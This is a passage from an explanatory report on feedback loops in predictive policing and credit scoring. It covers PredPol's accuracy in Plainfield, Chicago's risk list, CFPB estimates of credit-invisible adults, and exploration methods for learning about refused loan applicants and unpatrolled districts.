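*Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, a philosophical paper, also finds the self-fulfilling prophecy charge inconclusive for software that uses victims' reports. It suggests that such software might even underestimate crime in Black neighbourhoods, citing a survey in which 78% of white Americans but only 54% of Black Americans said they would definitely report a violent crime they witnessed. The federal figures suggest the opposite, and they are probably a better guide because they record what victims did rather than what people expect to do as witnesses.

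The paper's main argument, which does not depend on biased data, is that even an accurate forecast can be unfair if innocent residents bear the burdens of extra policing without having agreed to it. Singal cites a 2020 Gallup poll in which 81% of Black Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. This is evidence against the assumption that residents generally regard patrols as a harm, but a national poll can't establish that people in the few blocks with daily predictions consent to the extra policing.

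### Checking the predictions in Plainfield

Plainfield, New Jersey, was the only city to release enough patrol logs for an accuracy test. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,760 predictions from February to December 2018 with the crimes reported to the city's police. A prediction counted as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the predicted box during the forecast shift. The reporters excluded boxes that officers had visited, since a patrol might have prevented the crime.

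| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without a patrol | 5,722 | about 10,100 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that matched a prediction | 20 | 8 |
| Predictions that came true | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The headline of The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) is based on the last row. Even a perfect forecaster would have scored badly on that measure, because there were far more predictions than crimes. If each robbery or assault could match only one prediction, at most 2.4% of the predictions could have come true.

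A more informative measure is the share of crimes that the software anticipated, which was 14% for robbery and assault and 7% for burglary. The Markup judged this "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", but a rough calculation is more favorable. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and the roughly ten robbery-and-assault boxes in force at any moment covered about 2% of it, so boxes placed at random would have caught about 2% of those crimes. The burglary boxes covered a little under 4% of the city, and with only eight matches, their advantage over random placement could be luck. Random placement is also a low standard, since an ordinary map of past crimes would beat it too.

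Plainfield provides almost no evidence about feedback, because the predictions could hardly have affected the city's crime records. The police department bought the software and supplied it with data but seldom, if ever, used it to direct patrols. Officers entered a box during its forecast period only 129 times, or for about one prediction in 184, and officials insisted that even those visits were coincidences.

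### Records made by unlawful policing

Police records may be wrong before any software uses them. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) identified 13 jurisdictions where a police department had developed or used predictive software during a period in which government investigators or courts had found corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, records from the unlawful period were available to the software.

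Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about the systems makes it hard to establish whether the forecasts used the bad records that were available. They found strong evidence of a link between the records and the forecasts in Chicago and considered one very likely in New Orleans. For Maricopa County, Arizona, they could describe only a high risk of one. Los Angeles police wrongly recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, but no evidence confirms whether PredPol ever received those records.

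Bad records can also make forecasts too low or too high. In New York, retired commanders described pressure to keep serious crime figures down, and some supervisors persuaded victims not to file complaints. A forecast of robberies based on those records would be too low in the places where this happened. Some officers also planted drugs on people or falsified records to meet arrest quotas, which would make a forecast of drug offences too high where they did so.

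How long false records distort forecasts depends on the software. PredPol's formula used one year of records, so a false record would drop out after a year unless the patrols it prompted had produced new ones. A department that stopped its unlawful practices and forecast only burglaries would soon replace most of the tainted data. The danger is greater where the practices continue, or where a system keeps a person's arrests for many years.

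### Chicago's list of people

Person-based systems forecast who will be involved in crime instead of where it will happen. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which began in 2012, scored people from 0 to 500 on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as shooter or victim. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, more than 280,000 people had a score high enough to interest the police by 2016. The Chicago Sun-Times obtained the database in 2017 and reported that 85% of those with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no record of violence.

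A feedback loop can form more directly here than in a place-based system. Past arrests counted towards a person's score, and a high score could prompt a police visit. Officers visited and warned Robert McDaniel, although he had only a limited criminal record. If such attention led to an arrest, even for a minor offence, the person's score could rise again. The city's inspector general criticized the programme for attaching consequences to arrests that had never led to a conviction.

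RAND evaluated the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List and found that people on it were more likely to be arrested than comparable people who were not, but no less likely to be shot. This is some evidence that being listed affected how police treated people. RAND did not establish that the extra arrests raised anyone's score, and the scoring method changed in later versions. Chicago ended the programme in 2019.

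In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to pick out likely future offenders, and deputies checked on them more than 12,500 times. At least one in ten people on the list were minors. Former deputies said their superiors wanted them to press people until they moved away or sued. Four residents sued, and in 2024 the office paid them $105,000, admitted that it had violated residents' constitutional rights and agreed never to run such a programme again.

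### How PredPol disappeared

The Los Angeles police, PredPol's original partner, stopped using the software in 2020. The department cited its budget, but its inspector general had already said he could not tell whether the software worked, and protesters had campaigned against it. That year Santa Cruz, the California city where the company began, became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing. Oakland banned it soon afterwards.

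Other departments stopped using the software with less publicity. By late 2021, only 15 of the 38 agencies in the leaked files were still customers, and two of those said they no longer used it. Most of the departments that explained why they stopped said that they learned nothing new from the software or could not measure any benefit. The company, which had by then renamed itself Geolitica, later announced that it would close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a similar product, but said it had not bought the code behind the predictions.

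### What police use at the end of 2026

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Jim Bueermann said that forecasting tools were being sold under new names and could soon be standard. Ferguson argued at the workshop that an unbiased tool would leave out all crimes discovered by police.

Some departments use risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features of a place such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. Those features do not change when an officer makes an arrest, so new police records should affect the forecast less. The British government announced in August 2025 that it would fund an AI crime map of England and Wales, due by 2030, to forecast where offences are likely. Its planned inputs include past incidents and the behaviour of known offenders. Whether the map creates a feedback loop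 will depend largely on whether its designers separate what residents report from what officers find.

The most active American programme is the US Border Patrol's monitoring of millions of drivers across the country, which Tau and Burke (2025) revealed in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*. Roadside cameras read number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Federal agents may then alert local police, who stop the driver and give a different reason for the stop, according to CBS News' *Border Patrol quietly monitoring U.S. drivers*. EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* reports that by October 2026 the agency's predictive units were also using financial records and refusing to explain how they had obtained them.

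One such stop, in Bexar County, Texas, led to a trial. A sheriff's deputy pulled over Alek Schott, who sells oilfield supplies, and told him he had drifted out of his lane. Schott had attracted suspicion by driving from Houston to a small town and returning the next day (Stanley, 2026, *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over*). In September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable. The verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom (Putman, 2026, *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*).

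These stops could create a loop if their results train the algorithm, because police learn what is in a car only when they search it. As with patrols, counting successful searches would favour the routes already flagged, and counting successes per search would leave errors about ignored routes uncorrected. Counting arrests as successes could also mislead the algorithm. Stanley describes a driver whom police arrested on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars of his own cash, although their search found nothing illegal. If his arrest counted as a success, it would train the algorithm to flag similar trips.

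None of these reports establishes whether the results of stops are fed back into the algorithm. The false reasons police give drivers would also make a feedback loop harder to find. If the official record of a stop mentions only a lane violation, an investigator cannot tell from it that an algorithm flagged the car.

### Has anyone traced a full loop?

No investigation described here, even of the best-documented cases, has traced a complete feedback loop in a deployed system. That would require showing that a forecast changed what officers did, that they recorded something as a result, and that the new record changed a later forecast.

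| System | Did police activity feed the forecast? | Did the forecast change what police did? | Did the resulting records change later forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol in Elgin | Yes | The deputy chief says no | Not shown |
| PredPol in Plainfield | Unclear | Almost never | Almost impossible |
| PredPol in Jabri's jurisdiction | Partly, through crime reports | Probably | Not measured |
| Chicago's list | Yes, through arrests | Yes | Not shown |
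| Border Patrol's programme | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

Most agencies withheld the records that could have revealed feedback loops, so the gaps in the evidence do not show that loops were absent. There is much stronger evidence that data on police activity went into the forecasts and that the forecasts flagged some neighbourhoods more than others, but either can happen without a loop.

The leaked PredPol files could also be used to test for a runaway loop. The 2021 study added up each area's predictions over the whole period, but every prediction has a date. If there were a loop, the boxes should have become concentrated in fewer places over time, and more quickly in jurisdictions like Piscataway, where the software forecast drug offences, than in those where it forecast only burglary and car theft. Changes in crime could produce the same trend, so even a clear result would not be conclusive.

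A better test would be to run the published formula twice, once on all of a department's records and once without the incidents that officers discovered in the boxes, and compare the two maps. The difference would show how much discoveries by the department's own patrols had shaped its forecasts, but it would not show the effect of deterrence. The test requires knowing which incidents officers discovered, and Plainfield's crime reports did not record whether an officer or a member of the public had reported the crime.

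## What credit records show about people without files

A credit file shows when each account was opened, so researchers can see how a person's credit history began. People without a file are harder to study, and researchers can only estimate how many there are by subtracting the number of people with files from the total population.

### The first count

In 2015, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published the first estimate of how many adults had no credit file. In *Credit Invisibles*, Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara (2015) took the number of adults in each census tract in 2010 and subtracted the number who had a file at one of the national credit bureaus. That left about 26 million credit-invisible people, or 11% of adults. Another 19 million, or 8.3%, had a file that a widely used model could not score because the file had too little history or no recent activity.

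| Group (2010, first estimate) | No file | File but no score | Total without a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 19 | 64.5% | 19.3% | 83.8% |
| Aged 20 to 24 | 20.2% | 15.3% | 35.5% |
| Aged 25 to 29 | 8.9% | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| Low-income neighbourhoods | 28.9% | 16.3% | 45.2% |
| Upper-income neighbourhoods | 3.6% | 4.9% | 8.5% |
| Black | 14.8% | 13.0% | 27.8% |
| Hispanic | 15.8% | 11.9% | 27.7% |
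| Asian | 9.8% | 7.3% | 17.1% |
| White | 9.4% | 6.7% | 16.1% |

Credit files do not record race, so Brevoort and colleagues assumed that everyone of the same age in a census tract was equally likely to lack a file. They think this assumption understates the racial gap.

The result of the subtraction depends heavily on which files are counted. The bureau held slightly more files than there were adults in the country, because some people's histories are split across several files. The researchers deleted files that looked like fragments, and those deletions account for about 19 million of the 26 million people they counted as having no file.

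### Why the number halved

In June 2025 the CFPB corrected its estimate. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, explain that the original data left out every file that contained only unpaid debts in collection, deferred student loans or closed accounts, so people with such files appeared to have none. A smaller correction increased the number of people counted as having no credit record, because a file that contains only lenders' enquiries no longer counts as one.

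| Share of adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 11.0% (25.9 million) | 5.8% (13.5 million) | 2.7% (7.0 million) |
| File but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The current figure is 7 million credit-invisible adults as of December 2020. It is still a small difference between two large numbers, the number of adults and the number of adults with files. If the CFPB had overcounted people with files by 1%, it would have missed another 2.5 million without one.

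The American Banker headline *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* is accurate for the number of people with no credit file. But the correction lowered the share of adults without a score in 2010 only from 19.3% to 18.4%. Most of the people no longer counted as having no file were reclassified as having a file but no score, so a lender that requires a score would have refused them either way.

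The correction showed that many of the people whom the CFPB had called invisible did have a file, though for some, it held only an unpaid bill. By 2020, the largest group without a score was the 5.9% of adults whose files had gone stale, compared with 3.9% whose files held too little history. This matters for understanding the feedback loop because someone can get a first loan, repay it, stop borrowing and lose her score again.

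Kambara and Luce give no corrected figures by age, income or race. In the table of groups, the totals without a score are probably more reliable than the shares with no file, because the correction mostly moved people between having no file and having a file but no score.

### How people get a first record

*Becoming Credit Visible* (Brevoort and Kambara, 2017) traces the first item in the credit files of 1.09 million people who had recently acquired a file. Of these people, 77% acquired their file before the age of 25. The average age at which they acquired it was 25.4 in low-income neighbourhoods and 23.5 in upper-income ones.

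The CFPB estimates that about 65% of people who acquired a credit record did so by opening an account on their own, without a credit history. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't get credit unless they already have a history. Credit cards came first for 38% of people and student loans for 16%. Cards that require a deposit, which are often recommended to beginners, came first for only 2%. Among people under 25, student loans rose from around 10% of first records in 2006 to more than 26% in 2016.

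Another 24.5% relied on someone else's credit. Most of them borrowed jointly, often for a car. The rest became authorized users, who may spend on another person's card without owing the debt. The card's whole history then enters the new user's file, so an 18-year-old whose parents add her to a card they opened 20 years ago gains 20 years of history almost at once. In upper-income neighbourhoods, 30.3% of people had either kind of help, compared with 14.9% in low-income neighbourhoods. Brevoort and Kambara had expected poorer applicants to need co-signers more, and they suggest that these applicants know fewer people who could co-sign.

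Many people in poorer areas first get a credit file because of a debt they failed to pay. The first record was something other than a loan for 27.1% of people in low-income neighbourhoods, compared with 8% in upper-income ones. Most of these records were medical, cable or phone bills that had gone to a debt collector, and 87% were of a kind that can only count against a person. Phone companies do not usually report bills paid on time, so a customer can pay for ten years without getting a file and then get a bad one by missing a bill.

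### A trap or a delay?

For most people, lacking a credit file is temporary. Even by the first estimate, which overstated how many people lacked files, 91% of people aged 25 to 29 had one. The share of adults without a credit score also fell by about a third between 2010 and 2020, which would be surprising if most of them were stuck without one.

Some of the delay in entering the credit system is due to deliberate policy. Since 2010, Americans under 21 have needed a co-signer or proof of independent means to get a credit card. Credit cards then became less common as the first account on record among people under 21 and more common among those aged 21 to 24, which suggests that some people waited. Waiting does not necessarily lower later credit scores. The Federal Reserve (2021) found that people who entered the credit system at 23 had higher average scores at 30 than those who entered slightly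 earlier or later. However, they are a small group and may have been better off to begin with.

For some groups the problem lasts longer. In the 2010 figures, 72% of Black adults aged 25 to 29 had a score, compared with 84% of white adults the same age. At ages 50 to 54, the shares were 78% and 89%, a gap almost as wide. These figures compare different generations at one point in time, and the older group may have started out further behind.

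The study of first records covers only people who got one, so it can't show how many never do. It also used the old data, which left out files containing only collections, so it probably understates how many people start with a bad record. The figures suggest that a minority of people, concentrated in low-income neighbourhoods, are trapped. More of them have a file that lenders can't use, or one that counts against them, than have no file.

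### Scores that are less accurate for some people

Even with a credit score, a person with a short file may be at a disadvantage, because the score is based on so little evidence. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this among American mortgage applicants, using credit files for 50 million people. To include refused applicants, they checked whether people fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards, within two years. This is a rough substitute, since among approved applicants, only 35% of those who fell behind on the mortgage had also fallen that far behind on another debt.

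The measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC of VantageScore, a competitor of FICO's scores, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson then trained their own machine-learning models on 219 items from each file to see whether a better algorithm would close the gap. The table shows the results for one type of model on a smaller sample.

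| Model | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| One new model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| A separate new model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| One new model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

The new model closed about 15% of the gap, and tailoring it to each group added almost nothing. Most of the gap therefore comes from the files themselves. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Differences in file length, past defaults and the mix of accounts explain 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. The rest is mostly among people who have never defaulted. Less stable incomes might make their first default harder to predict.

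A lack of data is only part of the problem with thin files. Thin files without any past default were about equally common among minority and non-minority applicants (14% and 15%), but thin files with a serious default were more than twice as common among minority applicants (24% against 11%). Opening more accounts would not erase those defaults. In the St. Louis trial of credit-builder loans, the extra monthly payment also led some people who were already in debt to miss other payments.

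### What equal precision would achieve

An imprecise score can hurt good applicants even if it is right on average, because a lender that distrusts a score will rely more on what it knows about similar applicants. Suppose the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, the average applicant in a group has an 80% chance, and one applicant's score implies 95%. If the lender gives the score and the group average equal weight, it estimates her chance at 87.5% and refuses her. If the score is precise enough for the lender to give it four-fifths of the weight, the estimate is 92% and she gets the loan. In a group whose average is above the cut-off, imprecision would help weak applicants.

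Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lending on this principle. To learn about applicants near the cut-off, they used regulators' inspections under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to serve poorer areas. Banks lent more freely in the year before an inspection. The extra borrowers fell behind at similar rates, 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for non-minority borrowers. These rates give no evidence that banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

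In the model, random error was typically 2.2 times as large in minority applicants' scores as in other applicants'. Making the scores equally precise would raise the approval rate of minority applicants from 37.4% to 45.4%. The rate for other applicants is 54.5%, so this would close about half the gap without changing anyone's risk of default. The share of refused minority applicants whom a fully informed lender would have approved would fall from 9.7% to 6.0%.

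Approvals of low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. More precise scores would reveal good applicants in this group, but also bad ones whom lenders now approve by mistake. The 0.8-point estimate is less certain because the inspections had a statistically weaker effect on lending to low-income applicants.

Blattner and Nelson warn that unequal access to credit today leaves unequal data for tomorrow's scores. This is the thin-file loop, which they call "credit score hysteresis". They measured the scores' imprecision and its likely cost, but did not trace the poor data in people's files back to earlier refusals of credit.

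Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more hopeful about algorithms. Their model, trained on files from a million households, had an average AUC of about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a conventional score. Accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers. They attribute this to better predictions from thin and troubled files.

They present this as contradicting Blattner and Nelson, but the results are largely compatible. Blattner and Nelson's model also improved accuracy slightly more for minority applicants, and it ranked them better than VantageScore ranked everyone else. A gap in accuracy remained because the model improved accuracy for other applicants almost as much.

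Albanesi and Vamossy also found that the length of a person's credit history explains 8% of the variation in their model's rankings, compared with a reported 15% for conventional scores. Conventional scores may therefore penalize short histories more than the risk justifies. A scoring company could correct this without new data, but the correction would not help someone whose file is empty.

### Filling files with other data

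Rent, bank transactions and buy-now-pay-later purchases could all add to a file without a conventional loan, but some are more independent of the feedback loop than others. Landlords often check credit scores, so a person they turn away builds no rent record. Buy-now-pay-later firms, which let shoppers pay in instalments, also decide whom to lend to. Bank transactions depend least on past credit decisions, but 5.4% of American households had no bank account in 2019, according to a federal survey that Kambara and Luce cite.

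*Presumption of Creditworthiness* finds that alternative data have helped some people without scores get loans, but have also reduced privacy and increased the risk of racial discrimination. A young adult who lives with her parents to save money has no rent payments to show. Buy-now-pay-later loans had not helped people build scores by June 2025, when FICO announced new scores that include them. Industry insiders expected wide adoption to take at least two years, so any effect on thin files may not be visible before late 2027.

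New data can also make a person look less creditworthy. Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that lenders seldom report to the national bureaus, and the gap in accuracy did not narrow. Earlier research they cite found that the average payday loan applicant was already behind on more than half of the debt in her ordinary credit file.

One response is to report only on-time rent payments. Suppose 90 of 100 renters without files pay reliably and 10 do not. Full reporting would help the 90 and give the 10 a bad first record. Reporting only on-time payments would avoid creating that bad record, but lenders may treat a missing rent record as a warning once reliable renters routinely have one. Chile's deletion of default records had the reverse problem, because people who had never defaulted could no longer prove it.

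Rent records alone also can't show a lender how well rent payments predict loan repayment. The lender must see how people without files repay loans, and most of them have no loans. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner notes that some financial technology companies get this information by making loans and seeing who repays them.

### Phone-based lending in East Africa

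In much of East Africa, most people have little or no credit history. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) describes how digital lenders there use mobile-money transactions, phone data and the repayment of earlier small loans. M-Shwari, a Kenyan service, has lent over mobile phones since 2012. Research cited in the paper found that 34% of eligible people took its loans, and that the loans made people about 6 percentage points less likely to go without essentials after losing income.

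A lender can therefore use phone data to offer a first loan to someone without a credit file. But once it uses repayment of that loan to decide on the next one, it again learns nothing about the people it refused.

Kanziga and colleagues tested a scoring method on survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The method starts with a simple formula that a regulator can read and adds a machine-learning correction that is much harder to explain. The share of people for whom the correction played a large part in the result differed by 32 percentage points between those with at most primary education and those with more, and by 18 points between rural and urban residents. It hardly differed between men and women. A rural applicant refused credit by such a system could find it harder to learn what she would need to change.

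The survey did not record loan repayment, so the researchers trained the model to predict who had a bank account. They argue that this can stand in for a lender's decision about whom to consider. But a model trained this way learns to recognize the people banks already serve. A lender that used it to choose borrowers would carry the banks' past exclusions into its own lending.

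## Exploration: patrolling and lending against the model's advice

A lender can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so to find out it has to lend to some of them. Deliberately acting against the model's recommendation in some cases, to collect data the model lacks, is called exploration. Police can explore by patrolling places where the model predicts little crime, but they can also learn about many crimes there from victims.

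### Why a strict cut-off stays stuck

In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated a new bank that can profit from applicants with at least a 70% chance of repaying but doesn't know how credit scores relate to repayment. The bank first lends to applicants who meet a minimum score, then fits a model to those loans and uses it to set a new lending rule. When the first minimum was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the new rule was practically useless, however many loans the bank had made. Some lower minimums led to nearly ideal rules.

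Starting with a less strict rule doesn't guarantee that the bank will find the best one, though. If the bank refuses some applicants who would have been profitable, a rule that keeps refusing them can fit its loan data as well as any other. Kilbertus and colleagues also consider a bank that starts out too strict and retrains repeatedly, using a method that hardly ever approves the kinds of people it refused before. If the chance of such an approval is at most 0.1% per round, the bank has at most about a 10% chance of reaching the best rule within 100 rounds.

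This result depends on the training method. A model that extrapolates from high scores to low ones may approve some previously refused applicants by luck, which gives the bank data it did not plan to collect.

The paper's remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of approval. The bank could do this without a lottery by approving every twentieth person it would otherwise refuse. The Horvitz–Thompson weights, which fail under a strict cut-off, then work. A borrower who had a 5% chance of approval counts 20 times, and one who had a 1% chance counts 100 times, so a few unusual borrowers can distort the estimate.

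### Choosing whom to test

In the simplest scheme, the lender approves a fixed random share of the people the model would refuse. *JUBILEE* (2026) estimates the cost of random choices in simulated debt collection. Raising the share of random choices from zero to 8% lowered the expected score by about 0.5%, or roughly $1.50 per decision. The score is a proxy, and the paper did not evaluate the effect on cash from full settlements.

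If a lender approves a fixed share of the applicants below its cut-off regardless of score, many of those test loans go to people who are very likely to default. In one of the schemes Kilbertus and colleagues propose, the lender approves everyone above the cut-off, and applicants below it have a smaller chance of approval the lower their score. The chance is almost 50% just below the cut-off and approaches zero further down without reaching it.

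Researchers tested exploration on records from Florida, where the decision was whether to release an offender and the outcome was whether police rearrested him. A strict cut-off did slightly better at first. Exploration soon produced better decisions, and after 100 of the 200 rounds its total benefit was higher, even counting the early mistakes. The records may be incomplete because of earlier decisions about whom to release, so the test cannot establish how the method would have worked on everyone.

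A lender can also give applicants a higher chance of approval where it is less certain about them. Suppose it has made 400 loans to one group and 25 to another, and 30% of each defaulted. The standard error of the estimated default rate is 2.3 percentage points for the first group and 9.2 for the second. Another 100 loans to the first group would reduce its standard error only to about 2.0, while another 100 to the second would reduce its standard error to about 4.1. In Mansouri's tests on past loans, learning the outcomes of well-chosen loans also reduced uncertainty far more than learning the outcomes of random ones.

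*Exploration-Exploitation for Reject Inference* (Ding and Sykes, 2026) proposes a kind of exploration that makes no loans. It would select refused applicants about whom several models disagree, then assign them guessed outcomes. This is a form of reject inference and produces no new repayment data.

### Exploring just below the cut-off

*Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) limits how far below the cut-off a lender explores. Its method estimates how scores are distributed among people who would repay and among people who would default. It assumes the lender knows the shape of each distribution and has to learn only one number for each, such as its midpoint.

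Suppose the lender believes that defaulters' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 600 and a standard deviation of 50, and its cut-off is 640. The method sets a lower limit so that the lender expects as many defaulters between the limit and 600 as between 600 and 640. Here the limit is 560. The lender then repeats these steps:

1. It approves everyone who scores 640 or more, approves people between 560 and 640 with a chance of, say, 10%, and refuses everyone below 560.
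2. When the outcomes arrive, it keeps all the exploratory loans but only a random 10% of the ordinary ones, so that neither kind is over-represented. The discarding correction for patrol records works in a similar way.
3. It moves its estimate of 600 to the midpoint of the defaulters' scores between 560 and 640, then recalculates the cut-off and the limit.

If the true average is 600, about half of those defaulters will score below it and the estimate will stay near 600. If the true average is 580, about 58% of them will score below 600, and the estimate will fall to about 595 in the first round. The lender can also lower the chance of exploratory approval as its errors shrink.

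Yang and colleagues prove that a lender that never explores ends up overestimating the scores of both defaulters and repayers, and they argue that this leads it to set its cut-off too high. In the example, the defaulters the lender sees all score at least 640 and average 668. If the lender takes them as typical, it will conclude that a score of 640 is much riskier than it is.

That proof concerns a lender that ignores the effect of its own cut-off. A more careful lender could work out which bell curve would produce an average of 668 among defaulters above 640, and so recover the true average of 600 without exploring. This estimate would be fragile, because defaulters above the cut-off would still average 664 if the true average were 580, and a small error in the assumed shape of the curve could outweigh that four-point difference.

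With bounded exploration, the estimates converge on the true values if each distribution has a single peak, exploration never stops entirely, and the cut-off stays between the two estimated midpoints. In tests on 174,048 credit scores, the method corrected the estimates, and both accuracy and fairness improved. When it was used to predict high incomes from American census data, the estimate for high earners who were not white did not reach the true value because the data contained only 1,080 of them.

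Exploring without a lower limit corrected the estimates faster in simulations and led to fewer wrong decisions overall. When Yang and colleagues gave more weight to mistakes further from the cut-off, the bounded method, which sets a lower limit, did better. It therefore suits lenders that lose far more on the weakest applicants than on others. But it could miss good borrowers with very low scores, because it never tests anyone below the limit.

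Fairness rules also affect how fast the lender learns. A rule that lowers a group's cut-off brings in some of the missing borrowers by itself, but it narrows the band for exploration. Yang and colleagues find that the lender then corrects its estimates for the group more slowly.

### Patrols that see only part of the crime

*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) studies how to divide officers among police districts. In its main model, each officer can discover one crime a day. If a district has four officers and six crimes, police discover four and learn only that there were at least four. If it has three crimes, the same officers discover all three and learn the exact number. The goal is to discover as many crimes as possible while keeping the chance of discovery nearly equal across districts.

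Learning a fair allocation may be impossible in practice without some assumption about how crime varies from day to day. Two districts could look the same on ordinary days and differ only on rare days with enormous numbers of crimes. Elzayn and colleagues prove that a method that is reliable in every such case must at some point send each district at least half as many officers as it has residents, for many days.

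The problem becomes manageable if daily crime follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent events that occur at a steady average rate. Suppose a district has four officers. They will discover fewer than four crimes on 15% of days if the district averages six crimes a day, but on only 4% of days if it averages eight. The department can therefore estimate the average from how often this happens, even though it seldom sees every crime.

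This does not work in a district with no officers, because police discover no crime there whatever the crime rate. Whenever the calculation would leave a district without officers, the algorithm repeats the previous day's allocation. With that safeguard, it needs no random patrols.

Elzayn and colleagues tested the algorithm on reported crime in 21 Philadelphia districts, which together averaged 564 incidents a day. With 500 officers, the allocation settled close to the best available well before the end of 2,000 simulated days. The algorithm still underestimated crime in every district, but by similar proportions, so it divided the officers among the districts roughly correctly.

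The simulation assumes that reported crimes are the only crimes, that officers are certain to find them, and that patrols do not deter crime. *Censored Semi-Bandits* (2019) examines the case where patrols do deter crime, so police never observe the crimes they prevented. A department would then have to explore by sometimes sending fewer officers to a dangerous place, to learn how much crime its patrols prevent.

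### What exploration would cost a lender

Suppose a lender's model rejects 10,000 applicants a month, and the lender approves 3% of them at random for loans of $2,000 each. If 30% of these 300 borrowers default, each default costs the lender $1,200 after partial repayment, and each repaid loan earns $300, then the 90 defaults lose $108,000 and the 210 repaid loans earn $63,000. Exploration costs the lender $45,000 a month, or $150 per loan.

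To estimate a default rate $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, the lender needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

loans. For a rate of 30% and a margin of two percentage points, that is 2,017 loans.

| Share of refused applicants approved | Loans | Margin of error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | ±9.0 points | $15,000 |
| 3% | 300 | ±5.2 points | $45,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | ±2.8 points | $150,000 |
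| 20% | 2,017 | ±2.0 points | about $303,000 |

In Scarone and Baeza-Yates's experiments, 2% to 5% was enough. At 3% a month, the lender would reach the two-point margin after seven months if its applicants did not change. It would then have to wait for the last loans to be repaid or default.

A lender may need less precision than two points, because it only has to know whether a group repays more than 80% of the time, the break-even rate in this example. Suppose a fifth of the refused applicants share a feature the lender can identify and would repay 90% of the time. About 60 of the 300 loans would go to them, giving a margin of error of about eight points, just enough to tell 90% from 80%. Lending to all 2,000 such applicants in the next month would earn $300,000. But if the lender searched dozens of groups for a profitable one, some would look profitable by chance, so it would need to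 confirm the finding with new loans.

The cost also depends heavily on the default rate. The 300 loans would cost about $248,000 if 75% of the borrowers defaulted, which is roughly the rate Monedo's random sample implies for its refused applicants.

Yang and colleagues suggest smaller loans as a cheaper test. The results can mislead, though, because someone who would default on a large loan may repay a small one. If half of the would-be defaulters repaid the small loan, the lender would see a default rate of 15% instead of 30% and might wrongly conclude that the larger loans would be profitable. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, small loans slowed learning but lowered its total cost.

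### Experimenting on borrowers and on residents

People who get exploratory loans have at least asked for them. In the cost example, 210 of the 300 borrowers repay and may improve their credit records. The South African trial suggests that such loans can also help people in other ways. The 90 who don't repay get a default on their credit files and may face debt collectors.

Agreeing to a loan is different from agreeing to an experiment. The borrower might reasonably take approval as a sign that the lender expects her to repay, when the model predicted that she would probably be a bad risk. The lender could tell her so and let her decide. It could also promise not to pursue her if she defaults, but this would probably change how many people repay and spoil the measurement.

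Random approval also means that two applicants with identical files can get different decisions. This is easier to defend than refusing good applicants at random, because the applicant who is refused here is no worse off than she would have been without the experiment. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid random refusals of good applicants in the scheme that approves everyone above the cut-off. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method places no fairness rules on exploration, so one group could receive more of the opportunities, or more of the bad debts, than another.

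Residents do not apply for patrols and cannot decline them. A passing patrol may affect them little, and some will welcome it, but a stop burdens the person stopped. If one person in 100 is carrying something illegal, random stops will burden 99 innocent people for each offender they find. Elzayn and colleagues use a fairness rule that equalizes the chance of catching offenders across districts but does not limit stops of innocent people, which is why they call it a minimal definition.

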